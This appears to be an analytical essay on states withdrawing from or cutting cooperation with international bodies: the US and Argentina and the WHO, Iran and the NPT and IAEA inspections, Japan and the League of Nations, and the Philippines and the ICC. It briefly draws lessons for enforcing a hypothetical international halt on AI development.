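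Two outbreaks in spring 2026 offered an early test of Gostin's warning that the United States would learn of new outbreaks more slowly. Daily Sabah's *WHO members meet as hantavirus, Ebola outbreaks raise alarm* reported that shortly before the May assembly, health officials were dealing with hantavirus cases linked to a cruise ship and with Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The article does not show whether American officials heard about either outbreak late, or lacked samples or data they would once have received. Gostin's warning is plausible but so far remains a prediction.

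### The rejected health regulations

In his order, Trump also pulled out of talks on two reforms, a new Pandemic Agreement and amendments to the International Health Regulations. He declared that neither would have any "binding force" on the United States. In July 2025 his government formally rejected the amendments, which members had adopted the year before. It had a legal reason to do so, because amendments to the regulations bind every member that does not reject them in time, and the United States was still a member.

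The amendments posed little threat to American sovereignty. According to The Dispatch, they set up a committee to oversee how countries carry out the regulations, and national authorities to work with that committee. They give the WHO no new enforcement power, and they keep the article that recognises each state's right to make its own health laws.

The rejection is hard to reconcile with Trump's complaint that the WHO had failed to reform. WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 and then began negotiating an annex on detecting dangerous pathogens quickly and sharing vaccines. These reforms might not have satisfied him, but he gave up the chance to shape them. His government could still object from outside the WHO. In October 2026 the United States, Israel and Argentina opposed a UN declaration on pandemics that 153 countries supported, according to Arete News' *U.N. adopts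 pandemic declaration as global health divisions deepen* (2026).

### Argentina and other possible leavers

Argentina announced in February 2025 that it would leave too. The UN received its letter on 17 March, and Argentina considered the withdrawal effective a year later. Unlike the United States, Argentina had not reserved a right to leave. It relied instead on the Vienna Convention's rules for treaties without an exit clause, as Think Global Health's *Argentina, the WHO, and an Exit Door That Doesn't Exist* explains.

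Tedros rejected that argument in his report. The drafters had deliberately left out an exit clause because they thought fighting disease required every country to belong. The only ground for withdrawal he identified was a change to the constitution that a member found unacceptable. Members had made no such change, so he concluded that they should not treat Argentina's notice as effective unless the assembly decided to abandon its past practice.

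The World Health Assembly avoided a clear ruling on Argentina's withdrawal. Paraguay proposed recognising the exit, while a group led by Norway wanted to leave Argentina's status ambiguous. *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina’s Withdrawal From WHO* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) describes a day of bargaining that ended in a compromise on 22 May. The members took note of Argentina's letter, said they would always welcome the country's cooperation, and decided that no further action was desirable for now. Burci expected the UN to keep listing both Argentina and the United States as members.

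Argentina's exit from the WHO is limited. Its ambassador, Carlos Mario Foradori, told the Executive Board that the country would stay in the Pan American Health Organization and keep following the International Health Regulations, which require it to report dangerous outbreaks. If it does, the WHO will lose some dues and a participant in its meetings, but it will still get the warnings it needs most.

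By the May 2026 assembly, the only withdrawals at issue were those of the United States and Argentina. Israel came closest to joining them. Its representative told the Board in February that "strong public voices" in the country were calling for it to leave, according to Health Policy Watch's *Days After US Leaves WHO, Israel Warns it Faces Pressure to Withdraw*. He used this to argue for an overhaul of the WHO. Many other members have more to lose by leaving, since the WHO gives poorer countries technical help and distributes scarce vaccines and medicines.

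### Emergency declarations since the American notice

There is no good evidence that the WHO has become more or less cautious about declaring emergencies since January 2025. EMPHNET's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly* describes "a fresh Ebola emergency" in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but does not compare the speed of the WHO's response with earlier cases. To detect a change, someone would have to estimate when each outbreak first met the criteria for an emergency and how long Tedros then waited to declare one, as the Independent Panel did for January 2020. Two outbreaks in one spring would be too few to show a trend.

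The American exit may not make the WHO more cautious. The United States complained that the WHO had declared the COVID-19 emergency too late, so an organisation hoping to win it back would have reason to act sooner. Pressure to wait is more likely to come from the country where an outbreak begins, which may fear losing trade and travel. The WHO has not accepted the American criticism, and said in January 2026 that it had acted quickly and stood by its response to the pandemic.

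The loss of money may affect the WHO's response to an emergency more than its ability to declare one. By December 2025, financial support for its emergency contingency fund had fallen by more than 30 per cent from the previous year, according to Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Recap*. Tedros can declare an emergency without that money, but he has less to spend on the response.

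## Iran's unused threat to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Iranian politicians have been threatening to leave the NPT for more than twenty years, but as of late November 2026 Iran had not given notice. In that time the IAEA's Board twice found Iran in non-compliance and twice referred it to the Security Council, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Unlike North Korea, which gave notice within weeks of a demand for access, Iran stayed in the treaty and gave inspectors less and less access.

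### The finding of 2005 and the referral of 2006

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Enrichment can produce reactor fuel or, if taken further, material for a bomb. Inspectors then learned that Iran had hidden nuclear work for about 18 years, including experiments with enrichment and plutonium that its safeguards agreement required it to report.

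The United States wanted the Board to refer Iran to the Security Council in 2003, but Britain, France and Germany negotiated instead. In October Iran promised their foreign ministers that it would suspend enrichment and sign an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places than a standard safeguards agreement does. Iran began applying the protocol, although its parliament never ratified it.

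The arrangement broke down in August 2005, when Iran restarted a plant at Isfahan that prepares uranium for enrichment. On 24 September the Board found, by 22 votes to 1, that Iran's past breaches amounted to non-compliance. Twelve members abstained, including Russia and China. The Board postponed the referral. Days before the vote, Ali Larijani, Iran's chief negotiator, had warned that Iran might leave the NPT if other governments tried to coerce it.

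In January 2006 Iran broke the Agency's seals at Natanz to resume enrichment research. On 4 February the Board voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, and this time Russia and China voted in favour. Iran stayed in the treaty but stopped applying the Additional Protocol within days. A law its parliament had passed a few months earlier required the government to end such voluntary measures if the Board made a referral, but did not require it to leave the NPT.

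This was reduced cooperation short of exit, in which a state remains in a treaty but gives the monitoring body less access or information than before. This can be lawful if the state withdraws only what it had volunteered, as Iran did in February 2006. In March 2007, Iran went further and stopped applying an agreed rule that required it to declare a new nuclear facility as soon as it decided to build one. The Agency held that Iran could not drop that rule on its own.

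Inspectors could still visit Natanz and measure the uranium there, but looking for work that Iran had not declared became much harder. Iran's lawmakers kept up the threat to leave the treaty, writing to Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, in May 2006 that they might force the government to withdraw. The Security Council demanded in July that Iran suspend enrichment, imposed sanctions in December when it did not, and added more in the following years, but Iran remained in the treaty throughout.

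### The finding of June 2025

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its enrichment and apply the Additional Protocol again, and the Security Council lifted its sanctions. Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018. Perkovich (2026) argues in *How the Iran War undermines the nuclear nonproliferation regime* that the withdrawal damaged the foundation of the whole non-proliferation system, although few people saw it at the time. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019, and in February 2021 it stopped applying the protocol for a second time, again under a law its parliament had passed for the purpose.

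Meanwhile, inspectors had found traces of uranium at several places that Iran had never declared. The Board passed resolutions in 2020, 2022 and 2024 urging Iran to explain them. On 12 June 2025 it found that Iran's failure to do so was non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Nineteen members voted in favour, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and eleven abstained. As in 2005, the Board did not immediately refer the finding to the Security Council. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* explains that a referral would have required another resolution.

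Iran responded on the day of the vote by declaring a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Israel's bombing campaign began that morning and made the visit impossible. Seventeen months later the Agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

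### The strikes and the suspension law

Israel began its attack on 13 June, the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and a ceasefire took hold two days later. Iranian officials accused the Agency of preparing the ground for the attack with its finding. The charge seemed plausible to many Iranians because the attack began a day after the Board's vote, but an operation on that scale takes far longer than a day to prepare, so the vote cannot have prompted it.

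On 25 June Iran's parliament voted 221 to 0, with one abstention, to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. President Masoud Pezeshkian put the law into effect on 2 July. The law made further inspections depend on the safety of Iran's nuclear facilities and scientists and on respect for its claimed right to enrich uranium. It left the Supreme National Security Council, Iran's highest security body, to decide when those conditions were met. Inspectors left the country within days.

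Unlike the step of February 2006, the law affected inspections that Iran was bound to accept. Iran's safeguards agreement has no provision for suspending them, and under treaty law a state cannot use its own legislation to excuse a breach. The government has since avoided calling its position a suspension. In November 2026 the foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, said that Iran had not suspended its obligations and that the attacks had made it impossible to carry out safeguards normally, according to Sputnik Iran, the Persian-language service of a Russian state news agency.

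The law also let the government bargain, because the Supreme National Security Council could allow some inspections and refuse others. Inspectors returned in late August to watch a fuel change at Bushehr, Iran's only nuclear power station. On 9 September Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, agreed in Cairo on how wider inspections might resume. Iran cancelled the agreement in November, after the Board passed another resolution demanding that Iran account for its enriched uranium.

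### The return of UN sanctions

By then the Security Council's old sanctions were back in force. When the Council endorsed the nuclear deal in 2015, it included a procedure, known as snapback, for restoring them without a vote that Russia or China could block. Any state still in the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to carry it out. The sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted, and any permanent member that wanted them back could veto that resolution.

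Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the procedure was due to expire. They offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington. The sides did not agree, and resolutions to keep the sanctions lifted or delay their return each won only four votes in the Council. The sanctions took effect again on 27 September, New York time. Russia and China refused to recognise them.

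On the day the Europeans began the process, Iran's parliament voted to carry out its old threat to quit the NPT, stop all inspections and end nuclear negotiations with Europe and the United States, according to the Stimson Center's *Snapback Compounds the Multidimensional Crisis Facing Iran*. Iran made no formal decision to leave the treaty or break off all contact, and the Cairo arrangement followed twelve days after the vote.

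The sanctions mostly concerned arms transfers, yet the Stimson Center reports that the announcement alone caused another sharp fall in Iran's currency. The announcement also intensified the debate inside Iran over what to do next. Some reformists wanted the government to stop enriching uranium. According to *Is Iran Heading Toward Leaving the NPT?*, an analysis by the Israeli research institute INSS, the editor of the conservative newspaper Kayhan wanted Iran to leave the treaty, arguing that two decades of negotiation had failed to protect its nuclear sites.

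### What inspectors could still see

Before the strikes of June 2025, the Agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. This would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further to weapons grade, which is about 90 per cent. The Jerusalem Post reports that the Agency believed more than 200 kilograms remained at one site, but nobody outside Iran could establish how much had survived.

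Iran has let inspectors into some of the sites that were not bombed, but not into the bombed ones. By autumn 2026 access to the unbombed sites had shrunk too. Grossi told the Board that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors away.

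Iran's main answer concerned security. In a November 2026 statement to other member states, it pointed out that the United States sits on the Board and would learn whatever inspectors found, and that nobody could guarantee Washington would not use the information to choose targets. It also cited an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme.

This complaint is stronger than North Korea's 1993 complaint about espionage, because the United States had already bombed the sites in question. It also explains why Iran might refuse even to write down where its uranium is. But a government that was secretly moving the uranium towards a weapon would say the same thing, and inspectors would need access to tell the difference. The strikes also can't explain the dispute over the uranium traces, which led to the finding, because that dispute began before them.

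### The withdrawal bills of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, striking military sites and the country's political and military leaders (Mukhatzhanova, *War in the Middle East*, 2026). A month later Baghaei said Iran was reviewing whether to leave the NPT. He asked what benefit there was in a treaty under which "bullying parties" denied Iran its rights and attacked its facilities, according to *Iran Revives Threat to Withdraw From Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026), a brief from FDD, an American think tank that favours a hard line on Iran. He added that Iran would observe the treaty while it remained a party.

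The Board kept up its demands during the war. On 10 June it told Iran to account for its uranium and admit inspectors but stopped short of a referral, as Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026) reports. On 18 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, which gave them 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. They had not reached one when the period ended on 17 August.

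Iranian politicians talked more about leaving the NPT as the diplomacy failed. In July Ebrahim Rezaei, spokesman of parliament's national security committee, said leaving would be among Iran's options if the Americans attacked again, according to Xinhua's *Iran could pull out of NPT, change nuclear doctrine if US attacks* (2026). Within two weeks of the referral of 9 September, lawmakers went from making statements to proposing bills. RIA Novosti reported that on 28 September the deputy speaker, Ali Nikzad, said the withdrawal bill had the highest level of urgency and that parliament would take it up on the day it arrived. Two months later parliament had still not passed it.

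Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security committee, said on 23 November that the decision to withdraw belonged to the state as a whole. Once it was made, parliament would pass urgent legislation to give officials "legal cover" (Parlamentskaya Gazeta, *Fars: В Иране заявили о готовности законодательно оформить выход из ДНЯО*, 2026). A week earlier, another lawmaker had called withdrawal a "serious national demand" (Press TV, *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran*, 2026). But on Azizi's account, the bills are preparation for a decision that others will make, and they do not show that Iran is about to leave.

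The leadership had been more careful. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said in September that Iran had not decided whether to leave and that the choice would depend on how Washington behaved. In Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026), he listed Iran's terms for ending the war, which included the release of frozen assets and an end to the American naval blockade. In Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026), a report from 1 November, he tied a possible exit to renewed attacks.

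The foreign ministry used similar language. On 4 October Baghaei said that Iran was a member of the treaty "for now", that the debate about leaving was very serious, and that Iran knew its obligations while it remained a party, according to Sputnik Iran. On 23 November, the same day as Azizi's remarks, Baghaei said Iran had still not decided to leave, Sputnik's Chinese service reported.

Ali Khamenei, the late Supreme Leader, had issued a religious ban on nuclear weapons. Mohsen Rezaei said in September that Iran remained committed to it, and Pezeshkian rejected nuclear weapons at the UN General Assembly that month. But Khamenei's successor, Mojtaba Khamenei, whose view would matter a great deal, had neither repeated the ban nor spoken publicly about such weapons by late September. Iran could leave the NPT without wanting a bomb, but other governments would find that hard to believe if the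 ban had lapsed too.

### Why Iran has kept the threat unused

The simplest reason Iran has not left is that it can keep making the threat only while it is a member. Analysts quoted in DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026) thought the threat might give Iran more leverage than leaving would. As a member, Iran can also offer to stay, and to let inspectors back in, in return for concessions. Pezeshkian made such an offer in September 2026, saying Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

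North Korea's history qualifies this argument, since it could still offer to return to the treaty after leaving. But the other parties had never accepted that it had left, and it had a growing stock of plutonium to bargain with. Iran would be making the same offer with its enrichment plants in ruins and its uranium possibly buried under them.

Leaving would also be dangerous. Article X.1 requires three months' notice, which would give Iran's enemies a date by which to act. Israel and the United States would probably read the notice as a decision to build a bomb, whatever reasons Iran gave. They have already attacked Iran twice without such a notice, so staying in the treaty offers Iran little safety. Still, a notice could persuade governments that opposed those attacks to tolerate another.

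Russia and China both voted against the referral in September 2026 and joined Iran in a statement that the referral had no legal basis. Both can veto Security Council action, so the Arms Control Association considered it unlikely. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Grossi urged Iran at a Council meeting in October to grant access immediately. He could appeal to Iran's legal obligation but had little prospect of new measures to back him up.

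That protection has limits, because Russia and China are nuclear-weapon states under the NPT and benefit from a treaty that keeps their number small. They voted to refer Iran in 2006 and supported the sanctions that followed. Trump said in November 2026 that he had discussed preventing an Iranian bomb with the Russian and Chinese presidents. When reporters asked Baghaei whether Iran would need those governments' consent to change its nuclear policy, he said Iran would consult them but decide for itself. Even so, Russia and China would find it much harder to argue that Iran was the victim of a politicised inspection system once Iran had left it.

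Iran also depends on Russia for its Bushehr nuclear power plant, which Russia built and fuels. The NPT forbids its parties to export nuclear fuel to a state without nuclear weapons unless the fuel is under safeguards. If Iran left and its safeguards agreement lapsed, Russia would need a new inspection arrangement to keep supplying fuel lawfully. This may help explain why Bushehr was the last place where inspectors were still working in autumn 2026, though the plant was also undamaged and Iran had less to hide there.

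Iran would also gain little by leaving. The most obvious practical benefit, for a government with something to conceal, is that inspectors lose their right of entry, but Iran has kept them out of its most sensitive sites since June 2025 while remaining in the treaty. Giving notice would mainly provide a legal argument for keeping them out. A government could respond to an AI halt in the same way, by remaining a member of the body that declared it but closing its data centres to inspection. A long notice period for withdrawal would not prevent this.

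### The argument that membership brought no protection

Iranians who want to leave reply that the treaty has already failed them. Mousavian (2026), a former Iranian nuclear negotiator, writes in *War on Iran has triggered a fundamental crisis of trust* that the Agency monitored Iran more intensively than any other state for over two decades. He sees the treaty as a bargain in which states give up nuclear weapons in return for security assurances. On this view, Iran let inspectors record what it had and where, and then a nuclear-weapon state that belongs to the same treaty bombed those places, along with Israel, which has never joined.

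This argument has considerable merit. Other governments did not stop the attacks or punish those who carried them out. Around the time the sanctions returned, Iran, with Russian and Chinese support, tried to get the IAEA's members to pass a resolution forbidding attacks on nuclear facilities. INSS reports that American pressure on other delegations helped defeat it. Iranian hardliners can also point to North Korea, which left the treaty, built weapons and has not suffered a comparable attack.

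The argument overstates what the NPT promised, though. The treaty gives its members access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will negotiate on disarmament, but it does not commit anyone to defend a member that is attacked. The claim that Iran had kept its side of the bargain, which Baghaei repeated in October 2026, also conflicts with the Board's findings of 2005 and 2025.

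The argument also does not show that Iran would be safer outside the treaty. The attacks have weakened the case for staying, but they have not made it much easier to leave. Before North Korea had a bomb, it was protected by artillery within range of Seoul and by its alliance with China, and it built its weapons when the United States had decided against striking it. Iran would have to get from giving notice to having a usable weapon while two governments that had already bombed it watched for signs that it was building one.

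Iran's latest threat to leave the treaty is meant to deter a third attack, and it is not yet clear whether Iran will have to carry it out. According to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026), published on 13 November, the US midterm results had made a new full-scale attack less likely for the time being. Six days later, The Jerusalem Post reported growing speculation about new strikes.

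### Whether the threat restrained the Board

In both disputes, the Board waited a long time before acting against Iran. In the first, inspectors had reported serious breaches by November 2003, nearly two years before the Board called them non-compliance. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the Agency's safeguards department until 2005, later argued that the Board should have done so in 2003.

Participants mostly attribute that delay to Iran's bargain with the Europeans. John Bolton, then the American official pressing hardest for a referral, complained in his memoirs that Britain, France and Germany had shielded Iran from the Security Council. Hassan Rouhani, who led Iran's negotiators, said in a speech published in 2005 that Iran had used the calm created by the talks to finish installing equipment at Isfahan. By these accounts, the Board held back because Iran had promised to suspend enrichment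 and accept wider inspections. The Europeans feared losing those measures, which Iran could end without leaving the treaty or threatening to.

The threat to leave is also a poor explanation for why the Board made a finding in September 2005 without referring the case to the Security Council. The Europeans had wanted an immediate referral but gave way because Russia, China and many developing countries objected. Some of those governments may have worried about provoking Iran. But when Russia and China changed their position four months later, the Board made the referral despite Larijani's warning.

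The threat probably had more influence on snapback. In January 2020, after the Europeans had started the nuclear deal's dispute procedure, Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, said that Iran would leave the NPT if they took the matter to the Security Council. The Europeans let the procedure drag on and did not go to the Council for more than five years. They had other reasons to wait, since restoring the sanctions would have ended a deal they were trying to save, and from 2021 they were negotiating to bring the United States back into it. When they did go to the Council, weeks before their power to restore the sanctions expired, Iran did not leave the NPT.

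The Board's restraint between 2020 and 2024 is harder to explain, because its members had several things to fear. After a critical resolution in June 2022, Iran removed 27 of the Agency's cameras. After others, it installed more centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, or enriched to higher levels. A Board member who had never taken Iran's threat to leave the treaty seriously would still have had good reason to hesitate.

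Iran stayed in the treaty after the finding of June 2025, which is some evidence that such a ruling would not drive it out. Israel's attack the next day weakens this evidence, because nobody can know how Iran would have responded to the finding alone. Iran's first response, the new plant at Isfahan, suggests that it meant to retaliate while staying in the treaty.

The referral of September 2026 is a somewhat better test. Iran had warned two days earlier that it would retaliate, but The Jerusalem Post noted that the first reaction from Iran's mission in Vienna did not mention retaliation. Eleven weeks later the government said it had still not decided to leave. Iran was by then at war and already refusing most inspections, so it had less cooperation left to withdraw. Officials had also changed the condition attached to the threat. Larijani had linked it to coercion, Zarif to the Security Council,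 and Mohsen Rezaei now linked it to another attack. By 2026 the Board had good reason to discount the threat of exit, but much less reason to think it could rule against Iran and keep inspectors working there.

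## Japan and the League of Nations, the Philippines and the International Criminal Court

In 1933 Japan gave notice that it would leave the League of Nations, after the other members had formally found it at fault. Iran has so far only threatened to take such a step. Japan was also a great power, with a permanent seat on the League's Council. The Philippines left the International Criminal Court (ICC) in 2019, and the Court is now trying the country's former president, Rodrigo Duterte. His trial is the clearest example in practice of a surviving obligation, a duty or a body's jurisdiction that continues after a state has left.

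### The Manchurian crisis

Governments founded the League after the First World War to keep the peace, though the United States never joined. In its founding treaty, the Covenant, members promised to respect one another's territory and to take serious disputes to arbitration or to the League before going to war. The Council, led by the great powers, handled most disputes, while every member sat in the Assembly.

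On 18 September 1931 explosives went off on a Japanese-run railway near Mukden in Manchuria, a region of north-eastern China. Japanese officers had set them off without orders from Tokyo, as Myrup recounts in *Peace or sovereignty?* (2026). The damage was so slight that the next train passed safely. Japan blamed Chinese saboteurs, and the Japanese army that guarded the line seized Mukden and went on to occupy the region.

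China appealed to the League three days after the explosion, but the League took 17 months to reach a verdict. The Council could act on the appeal only if every member agreed, including Japan. In October 1931 its other members voted to set a deadline for Japanese troops to withdraw, and Japan's vote alone defeated the resolution. In December, with Japan's consent, the Council decided to send a commission of inquiry led by the British Earl of Lytton. On 12 February 1932 China used its right to move the dispute to the Assembly, which met on 3 March, according to Hansard (1932), the record of the British parliament. By the time Lytton's commission reached Manchuria in April, the Japanese army had set up a puppet state there called Manchukuo, according to the Library of Congress.

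The Lytton Report, published in October 1932, rejected both of Japan's main claims. TIME's *Japan China Five Wise Westerners* quotes its conclusion that the army's operations on the first night were not "measures of legitimate self-defense". The commissioners also found that no genuine independence movement had created Manchukuo. They proposed self-government for Manchuria under Chinese sovereignty, with protection for Japan's economic interests. They offered this only as an illustration, which the two governments could modify considerably. They foresaw that Japan might recognise Manchukuo before the League had considered the report, and Japan did so in September 1932.

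### A condemnation without a penalty

A committee of nineteen governments then drafted the Assembly's verdict. The committee agreed with Lytton that the Japanese operations were not self-defence, but accepted that the officers at Mukden might have believed they were acting in self-defence, according to United Press Association's *Japan in Manchuria*. Article 16 of the Covenant required members to cut off trade with any member that went to war in breach of its promises. Neither Lytton's commission nor the committee concluded that Japan had done this, so the verdict did not trigger sanctions.

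The Assembly adopted the committee's report on 24 February 1933 by 42 votes to 1. Siam abstained, and thirteen other members were absent or did not vote, according to TIME's *The League Crushing Verdict*. The Assembly's president, Paul Hymans of Belgium, declared the result unanimous because the votes of the two parties to the dispute did not count. The report called on Japan to withdraw its troops from the territory they had seized and on other states not to recognise Manchukuo. In a separate resolution, the Assembly appointed an advisory committee to "follow the situation" (League of Nations, 1933). Japanese troops were attacking the neighbouring province of Jehol as the delegates voted.

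Even this mild verdict seriously damaged Japan's standing. The day before the vote, Gibson, an American ambassador at talks in Geneva, cabled Washington that for the first time in history "an undefeated great power" would face humiliating condemnation by the whole civilised world. He also suggested that Washington might still want to keep Japan involved in future international efforts. Hymans similarly told the Assembly he hoped that both parties would eventually accept the League's offer and that neither would "commit any irreparable act".

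The wish to keep Japan in the League helps explain why the commissioners made their proposals so easy to modify and why the Assembly left room for a settlement. The League was also cautious because the unanimity rule had held up the Council and no great power wanted to fight over Manchuria. Days after the vote, the British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, told the House of Commons that Japan's actions did not "in the least resemble" an invasion by a foreign force. He stopped new licences for arms exports to both China and Japan but let existing contracts continue. China had already objected to an embargo on both countries because Japan was much better armed. On the League's new committee, France, Italy and Czechoslovakia thought it was too early even to discuss an embargo.

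After the vote, Japan's chief delegate, Yosuke Matsuoka, told the Assembly that his government had reached the limit of its efforts to cooperate with the League over China, and led his delegation out of the hall. On 27 March the Privy Council in Tokyo unanimously approved Japan's withdrawal from the League in the emperor's presence, and the foreign minister, Uchida, gave notice the same day. According to United Press Association's *Unanimous*, he explained that most of the League cared more about upholding "inapplicable formulae" than about assuring peace.

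The League therefore gained very little by avoiding a break with Japan for 17 months. In that time the Japanese army conquered Manchuria and set up a government there that Tokyo could not easily abandon. A harsher verdict would probably not have kept Japan in the League either, but a faster one might have had more effect, because in the autumn of 1931 the government in Tokyo had not yet committed itself to everything its officers had started. A body that softened an AI halt to keep a great power as a member would face the same risk, because training could continue while the body looked for wording that power would accept.

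### Two years' notice and the Pacific islands

The League's Covenant required two years' notice of withdrawal, compared with one year under the American reservation on joining the WHO and three months under the NPT. It also let a member withdraw only if it had fulfilled all its international obligations by the time it left. Japan still had an army in Manchuria, in defiance of the Assembly, so the League had grounds to argue that Japan could not yet leave.

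The League did not insist on this condition. The withdrawal took effect on 27 March 1935 (British Official Wireless, *Expiration of Notice*). The League's secretary-general, Joseph Avenol, told the press that the separation was "an accomplished fact" and that Japan no longer had "any right or obligation as regards the League". Gilbert, the American consul in Geneva, sent the text to Washington and predicted that the word "obligation" would raise questions (*The Consul at Geneva (Gilbert) to the Secretary of State*). Avenol also said he would do nothing to harm relations with Japan. The long notice period had given the League time to change Japan's mind, but the League had no new offer or penalty to use.

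Japan still had one important obligation to the League. It governed former German islands in the Pacific under a League mandate that required it to report on them each year and forbade it to fortify them. In February 1933, Matsuoka had said that Japan would not give up the islands, and that anyone who wanted them knew how to take them, by "bringing gunboats" (British Official Wireless). The League's lawyers concluded that Japan could not change the terms of the mandate on its own. Gilbert reported in a 1935 despatch that some League staff wanted the Council to confirm Japan's mandate formally and reassert its own authority over the islands, though they knew that the League would be "powerless" to take them away.

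The League's staff dropped the plan, presumably because the great powers disliked it. One official who had supported it later told Gilbert that silence was probably better. If the Council had confirmed the mandate, it would have accepted that a state could leave the League and keep a territory held on the League's behalf. By doing nothing, the Council kept its legal options open for a case in which it might be strong enough to use them. Japan voluntarily continued to cooperate with the commission that supervised mandates.

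Japan also kept its places on several technical bodies. In 1914-1918-online's *League of Nations and Japan* (2021), the historian Thomas Burkman lists the League's work on health, opium and intellectual cooperation, as well as the International Labour Organization. The League made this easy. Its lawyers thought a state that had left needed a new appointment to sit on a committee of governments, so in April 1935 the child welfare committee invited the Japanese consul general as an adviser instead. But the mandates commission asked why a country that had left should keep the equal trading rights in Palestine that the mandate reserved for League members, as JTA's *Mandates Body Reports on Japanese Dumping* reported.

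The remaining cooperation ended in the autumn of 1938, more than a year after Japan had begun a full-scale war in China. At the end of September, the Council finally recognised that members could apply sanctions to Japan. At about the same time, it was arranging to invite Japan, as a non-member state, to collaborate on technical matters (League of Nations, 1938). Japan responded to the sanctions decision by withdrawing its representatives from the mandates and health commissions, according to the New Zealand Herald's *League and Japan* (1938). It kept its mandated islands, and a foreign ministry spokesman said that the mandates had come from the victors of the First World War, not from the League (Wairarapa Times-Age, *Japan & the League*, 1938). Japan later used the islands as bases in the Pacific war.

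### The effect on the League's later work

Historians disagree about how much the crisis damaged the League. Thorne (2009), in *Viscount Cecil, the Government and the Far Eastern Crisis of 1931*, reports a common view that it marked the start of the Second World War and was the League's lost chance to prove its system worked, but he was sceptical. *Rules of the Game*, ChinaFile's review of his book on the crisis, describes such claims as fundamentally opposed to his understanding of diplomacy, although the reviewer also thought Japan's exit had left the League "prostrate with inactivity".

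Other historians have looked for causes beyond the League's handling of this one dispute. Lojkó lists several usual explanations, including that the League was trying to negotiate disarmament, which was hard to reconcile with coercing a member, and that its founders had not foreseen militarist and fascist powers. Lojkó considers these explanations necessary but insufficient, and points to a deeper, long-standing clash of moral outlooks. If that is right, Japan's exit resulted from the League's weakness more than it caused it.

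The League continued to act in international disputes after the vote on Manchuria. Three weeks later, the Council used the same procedure against Peru, whose forces held the Colombian town of Leticia, and Colombia had the town back by the middle of 1934. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935, the League found within days that Italy had gone to war in breach of the Covenant, then proposed economic sanctions. E-International Relations' *The Manchurian and Abyssinian Crises and the Failure of Collective Security* contrasts this response with the League's slowness over Manchuria.

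The League's sanctions on Italy did not cover oil, partly because Britain and France still wanted Italian help against Germany. The sanctions failed to save Ethiopia, and Italy left the League in 1937. The League had become quicker to condemn a great power, but its leading members were still reluctant to make the sacrifices needed to stop one.

### The Philippine notice and Article 127

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the ICC, entered into force for the Philippines in November 2011. Duterte became president in 2016 and led a violent crackdown on drugs. Estimates of the deaths during his presidency range from the national police's figure of more than 6,000 to the 30,000 that some human rights groups give, according to ABC News' *Ex-Philippine President Duterte's trial opens at International Criminal Court* (2026).

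On 8 February 2018 the Court's prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, announced a preliminary examination, in which prosecutors decide whether to ask the judges for permission to investigate. The Philippines gave notice of withdrawal 37 days later, on 17 March, and its exit took effect on 17 March 2019. The Court had made no finding against the Philippines or anyone in its government. Like North Korea in 1993, the Philippines moved to leave when an international body began making inquiries.

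Article 127 of the Rome Statute sets the rules for leaving. Its text appears in the ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Rodrigo Roa Duterte* (2026). A withdrawal takes effect one year after the UN Secretary-General receives the notice, or later if the state chooses. After that, three things survive:

- The state still owes whatever obligations it acquired as a member, including money.
- It must keep cooperating with investigations and proceedings that began before it left, if it already had a duty to do so.
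- The Court may continue to consider "any matter which was already under consideration" before the exit.

Resolution 1887 takes a similar line on earlier breaches of the NPT, but provides no court to try anyone for them.

### The fight over jurisdiction

Bensouda asked to open a full investigation in May 2021, more than two years after the Philippines left. In September the judges approved an investigation of crimes allegedly committed between November 2011 and 16 March 2019, the last day of Philippine membership. The government asked the Court to leave the matter to Philippine authorities, and the prosecutor suspended the investigation. In January 2023 the judges allowed it to resume.

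The Philippines appealed, arguing first that the Court could no longer act because the country had left (ICC, 2023). In July 2023 the appeal judges ruled against it by three votes to two, but the majority did not decide that question because they thought the government had not raised it properly in the lower chamber. Duterte's lawyers raised the issue again after his arrest, arguing that the Court had no right to try him. A lower chamber rejected the challenge in October 2025, as did the appeal judges on 22 April 2026.

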